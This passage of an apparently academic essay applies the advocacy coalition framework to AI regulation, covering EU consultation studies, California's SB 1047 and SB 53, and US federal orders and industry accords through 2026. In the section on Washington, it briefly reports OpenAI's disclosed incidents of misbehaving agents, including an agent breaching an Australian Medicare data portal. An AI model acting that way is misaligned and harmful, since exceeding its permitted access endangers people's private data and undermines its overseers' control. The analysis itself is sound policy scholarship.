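Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, derived the groups from the texts instead of defining them in advance. Lake extracted 440 position papers submitted to the European Commission's 2020 public consultation on AI, which took place before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and kept 326 after excluding those that were too short or not in English.

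A program then searched each sentence for set words and phrases. "Fundamental rights", for example, marked a deep core belief about rights, and "certification" marked a policy core belief about standards. Explicit demands counted for more than descriptions. Adding up the scores gave each organisation a profile of the themes it emphasised, adjusted for the length of its paper. Lake sorted the profiles with k-means clustering, in which the researcher chooses the number of groups. The six clusters, from largest to smallest, were:

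| Cluster | Main emphasis | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technical governance | Standards, certification, transparency, risk assessment | Mostly companies and academic institutions, with some NGOs, public authorities and standards bodies |
| Rights | Fundamental rights, discrimination, democratic accountability | 43.5% NGOs, with about 14.5% each from academia and business organisations |
| Innovation and competitiveness | Support for new firms, room to experiment | Start-ups, innovation networks, business associations, some public bodies |
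| General or mixed | Rights, safety and feasibility together | A fairly even mixture |
| Industry | Proportionate rules, legal certainty, workable compliance | 41.9% companies, 27.9% business associations |
| Medical and sectoral safety | Patient safety, fit with existing health rules | Medical associations, health technology firms, patient groups |

The rights cluster resembles the ethics camp. Business concerns that an American observer might call accelerationist appear in at least two clusters, and many companies were in the technical cluster, whose members took regulation for granted and discussed how to make it work. No cluster corresponds to the AI safety camp. The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when few organisations in Brussels were lobbying about uncontrollable AI.

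Lake concludes that beliefs cut across types of organisation, but the method probably exaggerates how much they do. It records which subjects an organisation raises more reliably than what the organisation thinks of them. One of Lake's examples is a sentence from IDEMIA, a biometrics company, about informing citizens of the benefits of facial recognition. A sentence demanding a ban would contain the same phrase, so it could receive the same code. In another example, a mention of the Catalan Competition Authority was coded as a deep core belief about markets. A company and its critics could therefore be placed in the same cluster because they wrote about the same subject.

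The number of clusters, six, is also partly Lake's choice, since the diagnostics showed no single natural grouping and five clusters gave nearly the same structure. The thesis is also inconsistent about how much text the program coded. In the main chapters, Lake reports about 9% of sentences on average, but in the appendix the figure is roughly half in a typical paper. Lake treats the clusters as groups of similar beliefs and does not claim that their members coordinated.

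Lake applied the same rules to the Commission's 2020 White Paper and the 2024 AI Act to see which beliefs reappeared in law. Regulatory design and oversight took up a larger share of the Act than of the White Paper, while innovation, liability and general talk of risk took up less. Beliefs about rights reappeared mainly where drafters could turn them into prohibitions or requirements for human oversight. From the White Paper to the Act, the technical cluster's profile lost the least similarity to the official text, followed by the rights cluster's, and the profiles of the innovation and industry clusters lost the most.

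Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", meaning that a law has to consist of enforceable duties, so broad hopes and principles drop out regardless of who holds them. This explanation is plausible and a useful caution against reading a law as a list of the winners' beliefs. However, the measurement is biased towards it, because the word "regulation" triggers the theme that grew most, and the Act constantly refers to itself as a regulation. Lake also did not study the negotiations, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone's lobbying changed the text.

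Scholars have also begun to apply the framework to military AI, which falls outside the Act. *Global governance of emerging technologies and the advocacy coalition framework* (Lo, Onderco and Polito, 2026) introduces a symposium that includes a study of military AI by Onderco and Javadi. The symposium examines more broadly how communities of experts mobilise around new technologies and influence global norms, so the relevant coalitions may cross national borders.

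### Who works with whom in the United States

In the United States, much of the evidence of coordination comes from the fight over preemption, the override of state laws by federal law.

In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal version of the strictest state rules on frontier AI and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. Based on the table of beliefs, safety advocates should at least have found this trade tempting.

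Instead, prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Leicht, a commentator who liked it, reports in *The Flood* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First network of political action committees (PACs), ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and left out the draft's safety provisions. Leicht gives two reasons for the campaign: the groups expected a better offer later, as more voters came to care about AI, and they had committed themselves to allies in the earlier fight against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Those allies included child safety groups, labour unions and right-wing populists, most of whom would never trade state laws for rules on frontier models.

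Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First look like the centre of a safety coalition, with connected organisations, money and a common strategy. Their alliance against preemption looks more like a bargain among groups that fear different things. A union worried about jobs and a parent worried about chatbots can both want their state to keep its power to regulate AI. The framework suggests the alliance will have trouble when the question changes from whether states may regulate to what a federal law should contain, and Leicht says its members agree much less on substance.

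Conservatives have organised separately. In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and other groups launched the Alliance for a Better Future. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, it planned to spend at least eight figures that year on lobbying and advertising, and its chief executive attacked companies for trying to eliminate state protections. A joint organisation with a budget is strong coordination by the framework's standard. But the alliance belongs to none of the three camps. Its members are family and conservative groups that want stronger protection for children online, though its launch video also raises the question of whether people will control AI or AI will control them, as a safety campaign might.

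Election spending follows the camps more closely. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Public First spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, who supports AI safety rules, and the accelerationist PAC Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leicht writes that one side's endorsement gives the other a reason to intervene, so both spend in the same districts. This pattern fits two opposed coalitions, though a shared PAC shows only that its donors coordinate.

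Even the safety side may be less united than its organisations suggest. Leicht reports that some prospective donors want to nationalise the leading AI companies while others want governments to recognise those companies as responsible stewards, which is a disagreement about the policy core.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, and Anthropic

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for institutional reform and greater resilience to AI's harms. They reject both a policy centred on superintelligence and a defence of the status quo. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They do not fit any column of the table, and they are not policy brokers because they argue for a position of their own.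 The three co-authors share a distinctive policy core, but for now they are better described as having a position than as forming a coalition. They could become the start of a coalition if organisations adopted their programme and campaigned for it together.

Anthropic is harder to classify because it takes political action as well as making arguments. It builds frontier models and asks governments to regulate them. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators of AI models would need no licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough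 and that it would rewrite it.

If Anthropic and its critics agree that frontier AI could cause catastrophe and that governments must act, their disagreement over licences is secondary, the kind the framework predicts within a coalition. The standard of proof is less clearly secondary, because it determines how much power the government really has. Preemption also matters, but Anthropic's promise to rewrite the preemption wording suggests that it was more willing to compromise on that than on the case for federal rules. On this evidence, Anthropic is plausibly on the edge of the safety coalition. Regular joint planning with safety groups would strengthen that case, and repeated lobbying against their main bills would weaken it.

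### Beliefs or interests?

A less flattering explanation of Anthropic's position is that a large company may welcome rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals cannot. Schneier on Security made this argument in 2023 about other big AI companies that were asking for regulation. If this is right, companies may form a coalition because they share interests, and supply beliefs afterwards as justification.

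Evidence from Europe gives the objection some support. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) uses the same 2020 consultation as Lake, but analyses questionnaire answers from 505 organisations in the EU. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and the importance of mandatory requirements, such as human oversight. The averages below are predictions from the researchers' statistical model.

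| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules, as a theory based on interests would predict. Lake's finding that beliefs cut across organisations holds only in part, because the questionnaire measured opinions directly and showed a clear difference between types of organisation. But even businesses averaged above 4 on the need for mandatory requirements, so the disagreement was about how strict the rules should be. Technology firms wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did, which does not fit well with a simple theory that the most affected companies resist regulation most.

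The gap between business and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Tallberg and colleagues had predicted this, partly because companies there had more to gain and partly because NGOs and unions there were more likely to have already encountered AI's problems. The second reason is closer to learning from experience than to self-interest. The survey cannot separate learning from self-interest, and a company's low level of concern may itself be a sincere belief that also serves its interests. The survey also measured preferences, so it provides little evidence of who worked together.

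Pechmann and Hinkel, in Policy & Politics, try to incorporate interests into the framework. They distinguish "material beliefs", about short-term benefits to an actor or its group, from "purposive beliefs", about longer-term benefits to society. They study policy on the roughly 1.6 million tonnes of munitions dumped in German waters after the Second World War. They trace a change between 2000 and 2021 from one dominant coalition that left most of the munitions where they were, through open conflict, to cooperation on clearing them systematically. Financial and political interests at first helped to keep the old policy in place but later coincided with environmental goals, and groups with different motives worked together.

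This revision gives Anthropic a place in the framework whether or not it is sincere. Anthropic can believe that frontier AI is dangerous and also expect to do well under the rules it proposes. But if any interest can count as a belief, the claim that beliefs hold coalitions together becomes almost impossible to refute. The useful cases are those where purposive and material beliefs conflict, such as a safety rule that would cost Anthropic more than its competitors. If Anthropic kept supporting such a rule after the cost became clear, purposive beliefs would explain its behaviour better than material ones.

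## Does the framework explain shifts in AI policy?

The framework's most direct application to American federal AI policy is *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* (2025), a conference paper by Maya M. Müller-Perron and a researcher at Maastricht University. Only its abstract appears to be public. The paper identifies two coalitions during Joe Biden's presidency. The "innovation regulationists" took a libertarian position and wanted minimal regulation, while the "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The paper compares the coalitions' beliefs, resources and strategies, and concludes that the innovation regulationists kept regulation limited.

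They may deserve the credit, but the lack of regulation is weak evidence of their influence. A federal law normally needs the consent of both chambers of Congress and the president, so most bills fail whether or not anyone campaigns against them. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law under Biden, according to American Action Forum's *A Look at the Biden Administration's Approach to AI Regulation*, and the administration mostly relied on agencies' existing powers. The ethical regulationists also won a requirement, in Biden's 2023 executive order, that AI companies share safety test results with the government. A stronger test of influence would be a bill that nearly became law, with evidence of what stopped it, such as the one in California in 2024.

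### California's two frontier AI bills

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million and took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, also describes what SB 1047 would have done. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance. A new state board would have updated the rules on which models the law covered.

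The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and several AI safety groups. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Kohler and Klaus (2024) observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the dispute exposed divisions within the AI community.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*, the bill had faced strong opposition from Silicon Valley and from senior figures in Newsom's own party. He signed 17 other AI bills around the same time, so he was not rejecting regulation in general. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, when smaller models might be just as dangerous.

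Heinmiller's version of the hypothesis about power fits the veto, since the bill's opponents needed only one veto player. The fit is loose, because Newsom did not clearly belong to their coalition. He wanted a law, but not this one, so he looks more like a policy broker with a veto.

Newsom then commissioned an expert group led by Li and two others. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener's SB 53 adopted some of these recommendations. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet.

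Legislators narrowed SB 53 considerably between July and September 2025 to answer its opponents. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Size threshold | $100 million to train the model | $100 million in company revenue | $500 million in company revenue |
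| Who could update the law's scope | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Largest penalty | 30% of the cost of the computing used in training | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Some participants changed position. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only qualified support but endorsed SB 53, which relied on disclosure instead of technical mandates. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37–0, an exception to the growing partisanship that Jacobson and colleagues see in AI policy since 2022.

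### Learning, agreement or retreat?

The expert report makes policy-oriented learning look plausible. Li had opposed SB 1047, and SB 53, which followed the report, won over some of the earlier bill's critics. But several of the final amendments to SB 53 went against the report. Its experts had stressed independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits. The experts had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build risky models, but legislators raised the bill's size threshold fivefold. Newsom therefore signed a bill to which his complaint about SB 1047 applies at least as well.

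Negotiated agreement fits no better, because there was no hurting stalemate. Companies could accept having no California law, and they could still ask Congress to override state rules. Trade associations were still opposing the bill in September.

The best explanation is that the bill's supporters retreated on secondary aspects, as the framework predicts for a coalition under pressure. They kept their core claims, that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and that the state must oversee it, but gave up audits, large fines and powers to change the rules. Something similar happened in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The version that takes effect in January 2027 caps these fines at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Supporters in both states probably accepted smaller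 fines to get a governor's signature.

One concession is harder to classify. SB 1047 would have banned the release of some models, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their safety practices. How far a government may control a company arguably belongs to the policy core, so the coalition may have compromised on a more basic belief than the framework predicts. But it also gained considerably, because California previously had no law on catastrophic AI risk.

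Later behaviour would help to distinguish learning from retreat. If SB 53's sponsors now think audits are unnecessary, they will leave them out of future bills even when they have the votes to include them. If the sponsors only gave way, they will try to restore audits. Interviews and internal messages from 2024 and 2025 would also help. Kohler and Klaus advised supporters of safety rules to learn from SB 1047 and adapt their next efforts, and the supporters seem to have done so. But learning how to pass a bill is different from learning that the old bill was wrong, and the framework's definition of learning doesn't clearly separate the two because it includes lasting changes in intentions as well as beliefs.

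### Washington's two turns

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The framework explains this well, because a change of president is an event outside the subsystem, and this one removed from power the coalition that had created the policy. Trump needed no one else's consent to revoke the order, which helps explain why federal policy changed in a day while Congress passed nothing.

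The turn back towards oversight is harder for the framework to explain, because the same president was in office. In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. By May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June then asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated the order as a sharp change of direction.

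The order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find and fix software flaws. That is a sensible response to a model that is good at hacking, so Mythos Preview is a plausible cause. The accidents at OpenAI are a less likely cause of the June order. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that most of the 19 cases of misbehaving agents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October dated from May or June.

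Those accidents better explain the White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In December the companies agreed to announce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in a similar way in June.

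The table applies the framework to these steps. The paths are inferences from the timing and content of each step.

| Date | Step | Likely path to change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Outside event: a new president | Policy core |
| May 2026 | Three companies agree to federal testing | Inside event: Mythos Preview | Secondary aspects |
| June 2026 | Executive order asks for time to test models | Inside event, perhaps with learning | Secondary aspects, but close to the core |
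| September 2026 | Six companies sign the accord | Inside event: the OpenAI accidents | Secondary aspects |
| December 2026 | The six companies set deadlines | No new path: they carry out the accord | Secondary aspects |

The accord was not a negotiated agreement in the framework's sense, because the government made it with companies and the main safety groups did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The accord was one page long, which made it easier for both men to approve.

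### Do voluntary commitments change the policy core?

So far, they have changed only secondary aspects of policy. The accord set no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The administration still looks mainly to the companies themselves to act. On the day of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

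Officials' view of the problem may have changed more than the policy has. A government that wants to test models before release presumably considers them more dangerous than one that merely wants to remove obstacles, and beliefs about how serious a problem is are policy core beliefs. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the June order set out the basic structure of a workable regulatory system but failed to make it compulsory. Outsiders could not judge that structure properly, because the White House reportedly planned to keep its testing framework confidential. In September, 28 organisations asked for the framework's release, according to *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House* (Rocco).

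*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text allows for its steps to eventually become law. If Congress and Trump made outside audits and federal testing compulsory, the policy core would have changed while the coalition behind the 2025 deregulation was still in power, contrary to the framework's hypothesis. Defenders could reply that a different coalition had gained control of the White House. Sacks's resistance to the June order surprised White House staff, so the administration was already divided. To keep defenders from using this reply to explain away any result, researchers should list each coalition's members before they know what Congress does.

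In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer gives a less flattering account of the June turn, saying the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". If so, a political feud would explain the turn better than a shock or learning. The accord fits this account poorly, since it placed the same commitments on Anthropic and five other companies, one of them run by Musk.

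### Multiple streams, punctuated equilibrium and Europe

Political scientists have other models that might explain the same events. John Kingdon's multiple streams framework treats problems, solutions and politics as separate streams. Specialists keep solutions ready for years, and advocates attach them to a pressing problem when the political mood allows. This opportunity, or "policy window", usually closes quickly.

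Multiple streams explains the timing of the accord better than the advocacy coalition framework does. Independent audits were in SB 1047 in 2024, legislators removed them from SB 53 in 2025, and they reappeared in the accord in 2026. The accidents at OpenAI supplied a problem. The politics were also favourable, because the White House wanted to calm Americans' fears of AI about five weeks before the midterm elections. But multiple streams explains less well why the audits came back as a voluntary promise, which the beliefs of the people in power explain more directly.

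*Looking through a policy window* applied the multiple streams framework to 63 American federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. The study coded the problems, solutions and focusing events (those that draw attention to a problem) in the documents, and examined whether economic or social aims dominated the agenda. The documents are too old to cover the events of 2026, but a researcher could apply the same method to the June order and the accord.

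Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory expects long periods of stability, broken by bursts of attention that lead to large changes. It fits Washington least well, because federal policy changed direction in 2023, 2025 and 2026, leaving hardly any stable period to interrupt. The effect of attention is also less simple than the theory might suggest. *Is technology governance changing*, a statistical study of the American AI agenda, found signs that public attention to AI in general or to its economic benefits influenced policymakers. It found that public discussion had no special influence on attention to AI's social and ethical effects.

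The models differ most in what they predict will happen next. The advocacy coalition framework predicts that the commitments will stay voluntary until another coalition gains power or the present one changes its beliefs through learning. Multiple streams implies that Congress will either act soon or lose interest, even if nobody's beliefs change. Punctuated equilibrium predicts a large change in laws and institutions, followed by years of stability. At the end of 2026 the first prediction fits best, but only a few months have passed since the accord.

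European policy changed more steadily. Ronit Justo-Hanani's *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union* (2022) traces the EU's reform from 2017 and compares three possible drivers: global economic competition, the structure of EU institutions, and the preferences of domestic actors. It concludes that all three together explain the different stages of an incremental reform. The advocacy coalition framework deals best with the preferences of domestic actors. It treats competition and institutions mostly as conditions under which coalitions act.

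Justo-Hanani's account therefore explains more about why the EU chose gradual regulation, and it fits Lake's finding that the need for enforceable duties shaped the AI Act. The framework still helps explain how people interpret competition. Accelerationists in Washington cite the race with China as a reason to avoid rules, while the EU regulated under competitive pressure of its own, so competition alone can't explain both choices.

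### Weak points and replies

Researchers tend to identify shocks after they see the result. Mythos Preview looks like a shock because an executive order followed within two months. If nothing had followed, it might have seemed like another product announcement. Weible and Nohrstedt address this problem by tracing how an event moved resources between coalitions. For Mythos Preview, researchers would have to show who gained access to officials or lost an argument inside the White House because of it. They could also choose a measure of shock in advance, such as the number of congressional hearings about a release, and count the shocks that were not followed by policy change.

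A second difficulty is that SB 1047 and the accord were only two years apart. The framework's users reply that a short study can still identify beliefs and alliances, even if it can't show whether they last. Ingold and colleagues' work on nascent subsystems is a version of this reply, because they study how coalitions form instead of assuming that they already exist. This is reasonable, but it means giving up for now on testing the hypothesis that line-ups stay stable for a decade. It also makes learning difficult to confirm, since a recent change of mind may not last.

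The speed of AI development is another problem for a model in which core beliefs hardly change. The model's defenders can reply that people interpret new evidence through their existing beliefs. After the same accidents and accord, Amodei and Sacks still disagreed about how much remained to do. Free-market groups have also been consistent. Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047* called the 2024 veto "a small victory in a larger war" against conflicting state laws. Details such as computing thresholds go out of date quickly, but they are secondary, and SB 53 requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

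However, some positions did change within months. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling the new oversight worse than anything Biden had proposed. The executives may not have changed their beliefs. A company that dislikes regulation can still prefer written rules to improvised ones, and material interests are enough to explain that preference.

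Amodei's change is a better candidate for learning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said the past few months had shown that investing in safety was not enough and that developers must also slow the improvement of their models. One reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Amodei already believed that the risks were serious and that governments should regulate, so the framework can treat the change as learning that strengthened existing beliefs within a coalition. But whether to slow AI down is close to the centre of the dispute, and Amodei had previously defended a middle way between building too fast and not building at all. If Amodei still argues for a slower pace when it costs Anthropic business and the accidents are no longer in the news, that will be good evidence that a policy core belief can change in a few months.
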